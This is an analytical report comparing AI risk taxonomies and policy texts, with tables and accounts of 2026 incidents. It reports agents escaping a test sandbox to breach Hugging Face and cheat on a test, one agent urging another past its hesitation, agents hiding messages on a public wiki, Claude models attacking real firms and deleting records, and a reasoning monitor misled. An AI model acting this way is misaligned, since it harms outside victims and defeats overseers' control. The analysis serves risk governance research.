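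Loss of control had more prohibitions, but nearly three quarters of them came from the Emirates. Governments also mean different things by the term, and no two of the four texts compared here share a threshold. Suppose an AI agent copies itself to a second server without permission. Guidance in the Australian state of New South Wales addresses this directly by limiting self-replication and requiring a kill switch. India's guidelines would call for human approval if the action was critical. Emirati ethics principles cover AI that hurts or deceives people, so a copy that did neither might not breach them. The EU's code concerns whether the developer should have gone ahead with the model at all.

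Few of the texts require the tests that would reveal either danger. Only two provisions covered uplift testing, one in the EU's code and one in a British document. Four covered testing whether people can stop or override a system, and three of those were from New South Wales. Only 22 percent of all provisions in the study were in binding law.

The sample was not random. The researchers also built their categories partly from EU law, which helps explain why the EU covers them most fully. This objection applies less to the finding about weapons, because anyone can check whether a text mentions weapons without using those categories.

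### Which bodies name which risks

A "yes" in this table means only that a text names the risk. The table doesn't show how strictly anyone enforces the text, and the EU's code and SB 53 define some of the same risks quite differently.

| Text | Weapons | Loss of control | Cyberattacks | Manipulation | Rights and society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | CBRN | Yes | Yes | Yes | Companies must consider them |
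| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act (state laws) | CBRN | Yes | Only without meaningful human oversight | No | No |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill (not law) | Weaponisation by foreign adversaries or terrorists | Yes | Through threats to infrastructure | No | Civil liberties, competition, jobs |
| China's framework, version 2.0 (guidance) | Nuclear, biological, chemical, missile | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI (guidance) | Biological threats | Yes | Yes | Yes | Systemic risks |
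| World Internet Conference (analysis) | Dangerous knowledge and capabilities | Yes | Yes | Through false information | Yes |
| International AI Safety Report (analysis) | Biological and chemical | Yes | Yes | Yes | Jobs and human autonomy |
| South Korea's AI law | No | No | No | No | Yes |

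## Where do rogue agents and weapon misuse overlap?

In 2023, a month after OpenAI released GPT-4, an open-source project called ChaosGPT turned the model into an agent and instructed it to "destroy humanity". Hendrycks and colleagues report that the agent gathered research on nuclear weapons and sent tweets meant to influence people. It got no further because it could not make long-term plans, hack computers or spread.

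A person chose ChaosGPT's goal, so the case counts as misuse. But a more capable agent with the same goal would have worked against human interests, and perhaps nobody could have stopped it. Most official lists separate weapons from loss of control, but cases like this one belong to both categories.

### Four mixed cases

An agent may go further than its user asked. Suppose a blackmailer tells an agent to lock one company's payroll system until the company pays. The agent discovers that 30 other firms use the same supplier and locks their systems too, because more victims will bring in more money. The blackmailer intended only the first attack, and arresting the blackmailer would not necessarily stop the agent.

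A person may also release an uncontrolled agent on purpose. Hendrycks and colleagues class this as malicious use, but besides malice they describe other motives, including the beliefs that AI should advance as fast as possible and that AI systems deserve rights. Someone with either belief might intend no harm and still be unable to call the agent back.

In the third case, a misaligned AI system seeks a weapon without any person wanting it to. Most weapons categories assume a human attacker whom the AI helps. California's SB 53, for example, refers to a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon, so a model working for itself would fit more naturally under the law's item on evading control. OpenAI's top threshold for biology also covers a model that could complete the whole process without human involvement.

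In the fourth case, an AI system gets people to act for it, as it would probably need to because it has no body. It might pay a courier who doesn't know what is in the parcel, or persuade a fanatic who shares its aim. The AI intends the harm either way, but the courier does not. There is a little evidence about such behaviour. In a 2026 security test, one of Anthropic's models looked for money to pay for a service it needed but found none. OpenAI's agents once discussed emailing an outsider to ask for access to a dataset, but decided against it.

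The table shows how the main schemes classify the four cases. It assumes that the AI system knows it is causing harm that its developer did not want, except where a person has released the system.

| | Agent goes further than asked | Person releases an agent | AI seeks a weapon | AI recruits people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who intends the harm? | The person, then the AI | The person, or nobody | The AI | The AI, and perhaps its helpers |
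| Accident or misuse | Misuse, then accident | Misuse | Accident | Accident |
| Critch and Russell | Type 3, 4 or 5 | Type 5 if the creator releases it to do harm | Type 3 or 4 | Type 3 or 4 |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Malicious use, then rogue AI | Malicious use | Rogue AI | Rogue AI |
| Shah and colleagues | Misuse, then misalignment | Misuse | Misalignment | Misalignment, plus misuse if the helper is a criminal |
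| Bengio and colleagues | Malicious use, then malfunction | Malicious use or malfunction | Malfunction | Malfunction |

Classifications disagree most about an agent that someone deliberately releases. Hendrycks and colleagues classify it by the person's decision to release it, whereas the International AI Safety Report puts loss of control under malfunctions. An official using the first scheme would consider who can get hold of a powerful model, but one using the second might consider only how the model was trained.

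### Why cyberattack fits neither category

Making a chemical or biological weapon requires physical materials and a place to work with them, but a cyberattack happens on computers, so an agent can carry one out from start to finish. A cyberattack could therefore come from people, from agents that follow people's orders, or from agents that go beyond those orders.

*How runaway AI agents could pose an existential threat to humanity* (Lee, 2026) describes two attacks that used AI agents. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an attacker used models from Anthropic and OpenAI against nine Mexican government agencies and compromised about 400 million records, including tax, patient and electoral data. In the other attack, a Chinese-speaking group targeted about 50 organisations, using a lead agent to divide the work among other agents. Although the title refers to runaway agents, both attacks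 are misuse, because the agents did what people told them to do.

The Mexican attacker gave the models tasks and left them to work out the steps. A person was in charge of the attack but apparently supervised little of it, so it is hard to say whether the attack would meet SB 53's condition about human oversight. As agents take on longer tasks, ordinary criminals are likely to carry out more attacks this way.

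Testing a model's abilities does not separate misuse from rogue behaviour either, because a model that is good at finding security flaws is more dangerous both when a criminal uses it and when it exceeds its instructions. The victim of an attack may not know which has happened. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July 2026, five days before OpenAI announced that its own models were involved. To tell a criminal's agent from a runaway one, investigators need to see the agent's instructions and a record of what it did, which the developer or user normally holds. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) therefore recommends what reports of such incidents should contain, and what developers should keep and show investigators on request.

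### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI was testing how well agents running on several models could find and exploit software flaws when the agents broke into Hugging Face, which OpenAI had not asked them to hack. The test environment was supposed to be cut off from the internet, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents got out and searched other companies' systems for answers to the test. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release.

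The agents were hacking to cheat on the test. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Most of the agents already had the answer they needed, but they kept hacking because they misunderstood how OpenAI would score the test. The extra hacking did not improve their results.

In one exchange, an agent paused after reasoning that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure. Another agent posted the word "GO" and a six-minute deadline. The first agent took this as authorisation and continued. No person was involved, but the second agent had much the same role as a malicious user, so the exchange resembles misuse of one AI by another. Other agents refused to take part, and some acted to stop the transfer of private data.

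OpenAI calls the behaviour misaligned and the incident a "warning shot". It says that without proper safeguards, capable agents can now take dangerous actions "that no human directed". It also says the events did not affect its customers' data or its products.

According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents that breached Hugging Face also got into a customer's environment at the cloud company Modal Labs and an account at another service. A monitoring tool had raised an alert on 27 June, but staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop.

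Outsiders have questioned whether OpenAI's account is complete. A September letter from the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) cites a press report that OpenAI let its outside auditors see data from only one week. Fortune (2026) describes a report by independent researchers that OpenAI's agents used a German-language programming wiki as a private message board for about two months. When the wiki's moderators began deleting the pages, one agent told the others how to keep going.

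### Four incidents with Claude

Anthropic's incidents began with a human configuration error that left its models connected to the internet during security tests built by an outside partner. The models had to break into a fictional target and retrieve secret information, and their instructions said they had no internet access.

- Claude Mythos 5 put malicious software in a public repository. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model got into a security company's database.
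- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. TechSpot reports that the database it reached held several hundred rows of production data.
- An internal research model broke into outsiders' accounts, then stopped when it realised that they were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

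*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) disclosed the first three incidents on 30 July. Anthropic first thought they were closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because the models had repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. After a longer assessment that also covered the fourth incident, it now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and to recklessness in pursuit of a task.

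The company reached this view partly by restarting the models in the middle of the recorded incidents and changing their inputs. When researchers gave Mythos 5 stronger hints that its surroundings were real, it wrote that it might do real harm but mostly carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal model seems to have stopped by luck, since it continued the attack in most of the reruns.

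Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had goals beyond the assigned task, worked with other agents or hid what they had done. This makes them quite unlike the scheming AI in most rogue scenarios, though the difference may matter little to a company whose database has been broken into.

Better isolation would have prevented these four incidents, but it would not always be enough. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate UK AI Security Institute test in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after researchers deliberately gave it internet access. The institute found no resulting real-world harm, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*.

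### The Medicare breach

The Australian case did little damage, but it may be the clearest sign of misalignment, because OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending, a task unrelated to hacking. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public data.

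OpenAI told the Australian government that the agent had read parts of the portal's internal files and settings and had created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or personal information. The company had recorded the breach internally by 12 August but did not report it until 10 September. It did so by emailing a public address for security tips, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days later.

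*OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary inquiry and called the breaches accidental and "not super sophisticated". "Accidental" fairly describes OpenAI's part, since nobody there wanted the agent to break in, but it less convincingly describes the actions of the agent, which failed to get private data from one institution and then targeted another.

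OpenAI found the breach while reviewing old records after the Hugging Face incident, so similar cases may have gone unnoticed for a long time. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company rated two incidents it discovered later "critical" but took months to find or disclose them. Victims often depend on the developer to come forward. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 percent had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

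### Classifying the incidents

The attack on the Mexican agencies appears in the table for comparison.

| Incident | Assigned task | Shah and colleagues | Hendrycks and colleagues | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexican agencies | Attack the agencies | Misuse | Malicious use | About 400 million records compromised |
| Hugging Face | Exploit software in a closed test | Misalignment | Rogue AI, organisational risk | Servers breached, some private data taken |
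| Claude Mythos 5 | Attack a fictional target | Misalignment | Rogue AI, organisational risk | Malicious software on 15 systems, a database breached |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attack a fictional target | Mistake or misalignment | Organisational risk, perhaps rogue AI | User data downloaded, records deleted |
| Anthropic's internal model | Attack a fictional target | Mistake or misalignment | Organisational risk, perhaps rogue AI | Outsiders' accounts breached |
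| Claude Opus 4.6, early version | Attack a fictional target | Unclear | Organisational risk, perhaps rogue AI | Outside systems breached |
| Medicare portal | Research medical spending | Probably misalignment | Rogue AI, organisational risk | Non-public data and internal files read |

Shah and colleagues distinguish a mistake from misalignment by what the system knew. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed, rarely questioning it, that the company was part of the exercise. A person who did the same might be guilty of recklessness, which lies somewhere between an honest mistake and a bad intention, and their scheme has no category for it.

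"Rogue AI" also describes these incidents only loosely. The agents did things people did not want, but the developers could still shut them down. None of the incidents would count as a loss of control under the International AI Safety Report's definition, and in Apollo's terms they are probably deviations, the mildest degree. None came close to the legal thresholds for a catastrophe.

The agents that obeyed did by far the most damage. This does not prove that misuse is the greater danger, because the Mexican attacker was trying to break into government systems, while the test agents were mostly trying to pass a test. An agent with the same skills and a more harmful goal could have produced a very different result. All of the incidents took place on computers, so they provide little evidence about whether an agent could obtain a physical weapon.

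### Which safeguards work against both?

A filter on users' questions would not have prevented the Medicare breach, because asking about medical spending is harmless. Such filters can block only harm that a user requests, so they do not stop a model that chooses a harmful method on its own.

Filters that check the model's own actions carry over better from misuse to rogue agents. Anthropic found that the cybersecurity filters it ships with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked its three main incidents. OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In a later test based on the incident, OpenAI also found that ChatGPT's standard instructions and software made its model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. These results are encouraging, but both companies assessed their safeguards after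 the incidents, when they already knew what to look for.

A capable model can also mislead a monitor. One of Anthropic's newer monitors reads a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness. It missed the Mythos 5 incident because it concluded from the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed.

Safeguards against misuse can even hinder the response to a rogue agent, because a filter cannot easily tell a defender from an attacker when both ask about the same flaws. Hugging Face's staff tried to use a leading laboratory's model to help them respond to the attack, but the model's restrictions on hacking hampered their work, as Fortune (2026) reported in July. They switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

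All of these protections depend on the developer keeping control of the computers that run the model. OpenAI's agents gained full administrator access to one of the company's research clusters. The developer's filters would no longer apply if an AI system copied itself to a computer elsewhere, or if a criminal stole the model's weights. Strong security around the weights therefore helps protect against both.

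Physical barriers do not depend on the developer. Many companies that make DNA to order, for example, check each order against a list of dangerous sequences and verify the customer's identity. The sequence check works the same way whether the order comes from a terrorist, an AI system or someone an AI system has paid.

| Safeguard | Against a person seeking a biological weapon | Against an AI system seeking one |
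|---|---|---|
| Filters on users' questions | Block many requests | Little effect |
| Filters and monitors on the model's actions | Work while the developer runs the model | The same, unless the system misleads them |
| Identity checks on the model's users | Exclude some attackers | Little effect |
| Security around the weights | Prevents theft | Makes escape harder |
| Removing dangerous biological knowledge from the model | Reduces the help it can give | Reduces what it can do |
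| Screening DNA orders | Can stop an order | Can stop an order |
| Detecting outbreaks early | Limits the damage | Limits the damage |

Hendrycks and colleagues recommended research into removing biological knowledge from general-purpose models, along with better detection of outbreaks and better protective equipment. Better detection and equipment would also help in a natural epidemic, so they are worth having even if fears about AI are exaggerated.

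Hendrycks and colleagues warned in 2023 that buyers could avoid existing DNA screening by making DNA with machines in their own laboratories. Customer checks are also less useful if an AI system recruits a scientist who has a legitimate reason to order DNA. Physical barriers do very little against cyberattacks, which need no special materials, so society relies much more on secure software and developers' controls to stop them.

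### Does aligning AI make misuse easier?

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that catastrophic misuse of human-level AI (AGI) seems to require that it be fairly well aligned. A dictator who wanted to use AGI to hold on to power, for example, would need it to follow his orders reliably. This suggests a dilemma, in which misaligned AGI might take over, while aligned AGI might serve whoever controls it.

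The paper raises concerns about many current alignment methods but does not treat the dilemma as inescapable. It describes a trade-off that depends on the context and says researchers have to examine it for each method.

If alignment work lowers the chance of an AI takeover but raises the chance of a misuse catastrophe, its effect on total risk depends on the size of each change. To use invented numbers, suppose it cuts the chance of a takeover from 10 percent to 2 percent and raises the chance of a misuse catastrophe from 1 percent to 4 percent. If the two never happen together, the total risk falls from 11 percent to 6 percent. If the chance of a misuse catastrophe instead rose to 12 percent, the total would rise to 14 percent. Nobody can estimate the real figures with much confidence.

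In 2024, Yum argued that aligning AI is likely to make the world less safe overall because malicious people could exploit aligned AI. He mainly criticized a proposal by the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini to build "language agents", which store their goals and plans in ordinary language. Kirk-Giannini shares many of Yum's concerns, but replies that the proposal's central claim was that it reduces the probability of a misalignment catastrophe. That could be true even if the proposal made misuse more likely, so Yum still needs to show that the extra misuse would outweigh the benefit.

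Another possible reply is that the trade-off depends on what "aligned" means. It is much sharper if the model does whatever its user wants, including making a weapon, than if it follows broader ethical standards and would refuse. But whoever controls the training decides what the model will refuse, so those standards protect better against an ordinary criminal than against a government or company that builds its own AI.

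Some attackers also need alignment less than others. A dictator needs an AI system that he can direct for years, but someone who only wants destruction might release a badly misaligned agent and not care what it does next. Alignment research would probably help the dictator, but it would help the second attacker much less and might even leave him with fewer dangerous systems to release.

The 2026 incidents provide some evidence for both sides. The Mexican attacker succeeded with models that followed instructions well, which is consistent with Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's argument. But some improvements in alignment may reduce both risks. When Anthropic's researchers added clues that an attack was unauthorised, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. OpenAI is now training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions and to stop when a task is impossible. An agent that checks for permission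 is less likely to go beyond its task and is less useful to a criminal who doesn't have permission.

A criminal could still lie about having permission, and a government could give itself permission. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung therefore want other protections alongside alignment: models that are harder to manipulate, controls that work even if a model is misaligned, and "especially good governance".

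## Can a risk be described by several properties instead of one category?

Some researchers describe a risk by several properties, such as who acts, whether they mean harm and how the harm spreads, instead of assigning it to one category. Two risks can then match on some properties and differ on others. For example, if a blackmailer's AI agent attacks more companies than he asked it to, the case involves both misuse and misalignment, but a scheme with one label per risk would require choosing between them.

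### The first grids

In *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, the computer scientist Yampolskiy (2015) sorted the ways an AI system can become dangerous by their timing and cause. The table gives one of his examples for each combination.

| | On purpose | By mistake | Environment | Independently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before deployment | A saboteur alters the software | Designers give it goals at odds with human values | Scientists decode an AI from an alien signal | It improves itself and develops its own goals |
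| After deployment | Someone orders a safe system to do harm | It misunderstands a command | A cosmic ray flips a bit in its memory | It passes every test for years, then takes over |

Yampolskiy thought AI made dangerous on purpose was the worst kind, because its designer can also build in every other fault. Nor can its danger be dismissed as a side effect that may never appear, which is how some sceptics dismiss AI risks.

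Classifying risks by a second property adds information, but it doesn't remove the overlaps between categories. Weapon misuse fits neatly into one cell of the grid, as a deliberate act after deployment, but rogue AI could belong in more than one. It could start with a designer's mistake, emerge as the system improves itself, or show only when the system stops pretending. Yampolskiy acknowledged that most problems fit several cells and that he put each where it seemed most likely to occur.

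Turchin and Denkenberger (2018), in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, used a larger grid that sorts risks by the AI's level and by whose agency is involved. The AI can be narrow, "young" (slightly above human level and fighting for its survival) or mature (able to rule the world). The agency can be that of people, the AI, both together, many interacting agents or nobody. Turchin and Denkenberger chose the level because it suggests how long people have to prepare, and the agency because it suggests whether to aim prevention at scientists, states, society or the AI itself.

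In the grid, a terrorist who uses narrow AI in biotechnology falls under human agency at the lowest level, which implies a need for early action aimed at people. An AI that causes a catastrophe in order to escape its makers falls under young AI. Turchin and Denkenberger say the grid drew their attention to neglected risks, including bioterrorists with narrow AI. This was several years before chatbots made AI-assisted bioterrorism a common worry.

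The grid fits later events less well in other ways. In its main timeline, an AI first surpasses most people in ability, then rebels, then escapes. The agents in the Hugging Face breach escaped from a test to cheat on it, without rebelling first.

Naming one agent can also mislead. Turchin and Denkenberger accept that accidents have several causes, but they think most have a main contributor that prevention should target. They cite the 2018 Uber crash, where they thought the car clearly needed to get better at recognising pedestrians. Better recognition would not have fixed the emergency brake, which was switched off.

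### A database of 1,725 risks

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and elsewhere collected risks that others had already described, then classified each one by the same set of properties.

*The AI risk repository* describes a search that found 17,288 records. Software that learned from the reviewers' choices put promising papers first, and the reviewers stopped after screening 7,945, when they were no longer finding relevant papers. They read 91 in full and kept 43. Recommendations from experts and the public later added 31 documents, for a total of 74. The team copied each risk as its source presented it, which produced 1,725 entries by the 2026 edition. The first release, in August 2024, had about 770, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025).

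For causes, the team started from Yampolskiy's grid but found "cause" too broad to apply consistently. They split it into two questions and kept his question about timing:

- Entity: does a human or an AI system cause the risk? Humans account for 38 percent of entries and AI for 42 percent.
- Intent: is the harm an expected result of pursuing a goal? The entries divide evenly, with 35 percent intentional and 35 percent unintentional.
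- Timing: does the risk occur before or after deployment? Only 13 percent of entries come before and 62 percent after.

The remaining entries under each question are ambiguous or involve both answers. Each of the three questions has three possible answers, which gives 27 combinations. The most common, with 18 percent of entries, is harm that a human causes intentionally after deployment, which includes most weapon misuse. Harm that an AI system causes after deployment accounts for 14 percent of entries when it is unintentional and 5 percent when it is intentional.

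Because the classification records entity (who or what causes a harm) separately from intent, it can describe an AI system as causing harm intentionally. Harm from a rogue AI therefore no longer has to be classified as an accident.

The team also sorted the entries by type of harm into seven domains and 24 subdomains. They began with a DeepMind taxonomy of risks from language models, which did not cover AI that pursues its own goals, and added a seventh domain for failures of AI safety. Weapons share a subdomain with cyberattacks. No subdomain is called "loss of control", but three cover parts of it.

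| Subdomain | Share of entries | Share of documents | Most common combination of entity and intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 5% | 60% | Human, intentional (75%) |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 7% | 49% | AI, intentional (51%) |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 5% | 26% | AI, intentional (67%) |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 3% | 34% | Neither clearly specified (35%) |

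The 5 percent for weapons is a rough figure for CBRNE. It includes cyberattacks and autonomous weapons, and it leaves out some entries about models that can help develop weapons, because those are classified under dangerous capabilities.

The shares of entries also depend on how finely each document divides the subject, because one that splits a danger into ten parts adds ten entries. Nine documents added to the database in April 2025 contributed about 600 entries, or roughly 67 each, while the original 43 averaged about 18. The share of documents that mention a risk is less sensitive to this, and by that measure weapons and cyberattacks are among the most widely recognised risks.

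Neither share measures how likely or severe a risk is, because the database doesn't record that information. A single reviewer classified each entry, and the team has not yet formally tested whether outsiders would classify the risks the same way.

### Chin's seven dimensions

Chin describes each of six catastrophic risks using seven properties, or dimensions. The idea has a precedent in psychiatry, where some clinicians rate patients on several scales as well as giving a diagnosis. This table shows the ratings in Chin's summary for four of the risks. "Sudden" loss of control means that an AI system rapidly becomes superintelligent and takes over, while "gradual" means that many smaller disruptions wear down society's resilience until something triggers a catastrophe.

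| Dimension | What it asks | CBRN | Cyber offence | Sudden loss of control | Gradual loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Is the harm deliberate? | Intentional | Intentional | Variable | Unintentional |
| Competency | Does the AI succeed at something unwanted, or fail at something wanted? | Competent | Competent | Competent | Competent |
| Entity | Who acts? | Humans | Variable | AI | Variable |
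| Polarity | Does the harm come from one agent or from many interacting? | Single-agent | Single-agent | Single-agent | Multi-agent |
| Linearity | Is there a direct chain of events, or are there feedback loops and cascades? | Linear | Linear | Linear | Non-linear |
| Reach | Does the harm stay with those involved, or spill over to others? | Internalised | Internalised | Internalised | Internalised |
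| Order | Is the harm a direct effect, or a consequence of some earlier effect? | First-order | First-order | First-order | First-order |

"Variable" means that the dimension isn't specific to that risk. A cyberattack, for example, could come from a person or entirely from AI agents.

These risks differ on only four of the dimensions. Competency, reach and order matter more for the other two risks in the summary. Environmental damage from data centres is "externalised" because it falls on people who have nothing to do with AI, and a war that results from an AI race is "second-order".

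Most of the ratings come with suggested safeguards. For intentional risks, Chin recommends checking customers' identities and looking for malicious use. For non-linear risks, Chin recommends methods designed for complex systems, such as the one Barrett and colleagues used to study control as a feedback loop. A developer can therefore rate an unfamiliar risk and find some sensible precautions before anyone agrees on what to call it.

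### Is "loss of control" one risk?

The ratings allow a simple comparison. For each pair of risks, count the dimensions on which the two ratings differ.

| | Cyber offence | Sudden loss of control | Gradual loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Cyber offence | | 2 | 3 |
| Sudden loss of control | | | 4 |

CBRN and cyber offence differ in only one property, entity, while CBRN and sudden loss of control differ in two, entity and intent. Sudden and gradual loss of control differ in four (intent, entity, polarity and linearity), so by this count sudden loss of control has more in common with a terrorist's chemical attack than with gradual loss of control.

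The count is crude, partly because it treats "variable" and "intentional" as different ratings, although a variable risk may well be intentional. A stricter count, which includes only direct opposites such as humans and AI, gives one difference between CBRN and sudden loss of control, and two between the two kinds of loss of control. Polarity and linearity are also closely related, since feedback loops often arise when many agents interact. Merging them in the original count leaves two differences between CBRN and sudden loss of control, and three between the two kinds of loss of control. The pairs tie only if both corrections are made.

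The result suggests that loss of control could happen in two very different ways, suddenly or gradually. Chin compares a sudden loss to the 1973 coup in Chile, in which the armed forces overthrew an elected government that could do little to stop them. The comparison for a gradual loss is the flash crash of 2010, which came only after traders had spent years handing decisions to algorithms.

Sudden takeover and gradual loss of control also need different safeguards. Chin places most safeguards against a sudden takeover before the dangerous system exists, such as halting development as models approach dangerous levels of automated research. This works poorly against gradual loss of control, where the hazard is AI that does many jobs well, which most people want. Safeguards against that risk have to come later, by shaping how society adopts AI and ensuring that people can still meet their needs.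 Testing a single model for signs of a takeover therefore covers only one of the two risks labelled "loss of control".

The MIT database divides the subject similarly, listing Chin's six risks under five subdomains. Judging by their descriptions, CBRN and cyber offence appear to share a subdomain, while the two kinds of loss of control appear to be in separate domains. This similarity is modest support, because the MIT team worked from Chin's wording.

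### Do the ratings hold up?

The summary table in Chin's paper rates gradual loss of control as competent and first-order, but the main text rates it as variable on both dimensions. The main text seems more accurate, because people could come to depend on AI that fails as well as on AI that succeeds, and Chin's own example of a second-order effect is political instability after AI causes mass unemployment. By the main text's ratings, the two kinds of loss of control differ on six of the seven dimensions, all except reach. This strengthens the argument about the label, but the mismatch between table and text also shows how easily a rating can change.

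Reach is the least convincing dimension. Chin defines an internalised risk as one whose consequences fall mainly on people or organisations directly involved in the activity, and rates CBRN as internalised. The targets of an attack are arguably involved in it, but an epidemic would also infect people on other continents with no connection to the attacker, the target or the AI. The same rating for a sudden takeover is even stranger, because Chin's example of one ends in human extinction.

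Chin may have meant to distinguish direct harm from side effects, such as pollution, but the order dimension already covers something close to that. If only the CBRN rating were corrected, CBRN would differ from sudden loss of control in three ways, still fewer than the four differences between the two kinds of loss of control. The error matters more in practice. The safeguards suggested for externalised risks include assessing the impact on outsiders, and a developer relying on the table would not look for those safeguards when considering a pandemic.

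Two risks can also have the same ratings but need different responses. Chin mentions that AI-enabled surveillance by an authoritarian state has similar dimensions to CBRN but arises in a very different way. Identity checks on customers might stop a terrorist, but they would do little to stop a government that runs its own AI.

For this reason, Chin pairs the dimensions with flowcharts of risk pathways. The biological flowchart starts with a design tool, which the developer can limit, and ends with a pandemic, which health authorities can limit.

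The flowchart for a sudden takeover follows a fictional scenario in which a superintelligent AI creates biological weapons and builds drones. Both chains include a biological weapon, so some of the same safeguards apply to both, which the dimensions alone would not show. Each flowchart covers only one scenario and gives no probabilities.

### What the extra detail costs

Dimensions are probably most useful for describing a particular event. In Chin's terms, the Hugging Face breach was competent, multi-agent and externalised, with AI as the entity. Calling it "misalignment" would direct attention to how OpenAI trained the models. The fuller description also gives reasons to monitor how agents communicate and to ask in advance which outsiders they could hurt.

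Intent is harder to rate because Chin's dimension doesn't specify whose intent counts. The agents meant to break in, but nobody at OpenAI wanted them to. The MIT scheme is clearer here because it counts a harm as intentional if it was an expected result of pursuing a goal, and the goal can be the AI's.

The main drawback is complexity. Yampolskiy's grid has eight cells and the MIT causal scheme has 27 combinations. Chin's dimensions allow 192, even without the "variable" rating, and no company could prepare a separate plan for each.

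Rating a risk on more dimensions also gives analysts more chances to disagree. If two analysts agreed 90 percent of the time on each dimension, and their disagreements were independent, they would agree on all seven dimensions only 48 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for three dimensions. This matters most to a regulator, which needs companies to classify the same case in the same way.

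None of the seven dimensions measures severity or likelihood. A pandemic that kills millions and a letter containing anthrax could have the same ratings, although only the pandemic would be a catastrophe by most definitions. A developer would need more information to decide which to deal with first.

Short names remain useful because a law or safety framework has to state which dangers a company must test for, and "CBRN" does this in one word. Chin also starts with such names, taking six commonly discussed risks, half of them chosen because leading AI companies already test for them, and then rates the dimensions of each risk.

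## What do lists built around rogue agents and weapons leave out?

AI companies usually test their models for risks from CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and sudden loss of control. Critics have proposed adding small harms that accumulate, a gradual loss of human influence, the seizure of power by a few people, and failures among many interacting AI agents. Others complain that catastrophe already gets too much attention.

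An addition to these lists may be a new kind of catastrophe, a contributing cause of one already listed, or a slower route to it. A slower route can still deserve its own entry if it needs different safeguards.

### How small harms could add up

Most writers on existential risk from AI imagine a sudden event, such as a superintelligent system seizing control. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) calls this decisive risk and contrasts it with accumulative risk, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until a shock causes an unrecoverable collapse. Climate change builds up in a similar way, through many emissions that each have little effect.

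Her account has four steps:

1. Many separate AI systems cause local harm. Deepfakes make news harder to trust, for example, and automation puts people out of work.
2. The harm spreads, because economic, political and military systems depend on one another.
3. The harms reinforce one another. A government that expands surveillance provokes resistance, then responds with more surveillance.
4. Institutions lose their ability to recover, until a shock they could once have absorbed brings them down.

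Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 percent control over 70 percent of the world's wealth. An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and years of disinformation make it hard to coordinate a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

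The cyberattack that starts the collapse in Kasirzadeh's story is enormous, although she writes that a "modest perturbation" could be enough. Blackouts across three continents would be a catastrophe even in a healthy society, and cyberattacks are already on the standard lists. The story therefore works best as an argument about a contributing cause, the earlier damage that makes a terrible event permanent. Anyone who studied only the cyberattack, as a single-incident rule encourages, would miss why society could not recover.

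It is less clear that the collapse would be permanent, because civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows that shocks spread fast, but it is also an example of recovery.

Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh thinks this complexity is a reason to monitor them better. She proposes a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share data, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system. She also proposes central oversight of the most advanced AI and calls for simulations to test the hypothesis.

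### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a catastrophe that could happen without a final shock. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. A less visible but more important reason, according to the paper, is that these systems cannot run without people. For example, a government that let its population starve would soon run out of taxpayers and soldiers.

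If AI can do the work instead, this protection disappears. Deliberate control also weakens, because a strike achieves little when nobody needs the strikers.

| System | Why it needs people now | How AI could change this | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Workers earn the money they spend as customers | Companies replace workers, and AI makes more of the spending decisions | Output grows, but less of it is for people |
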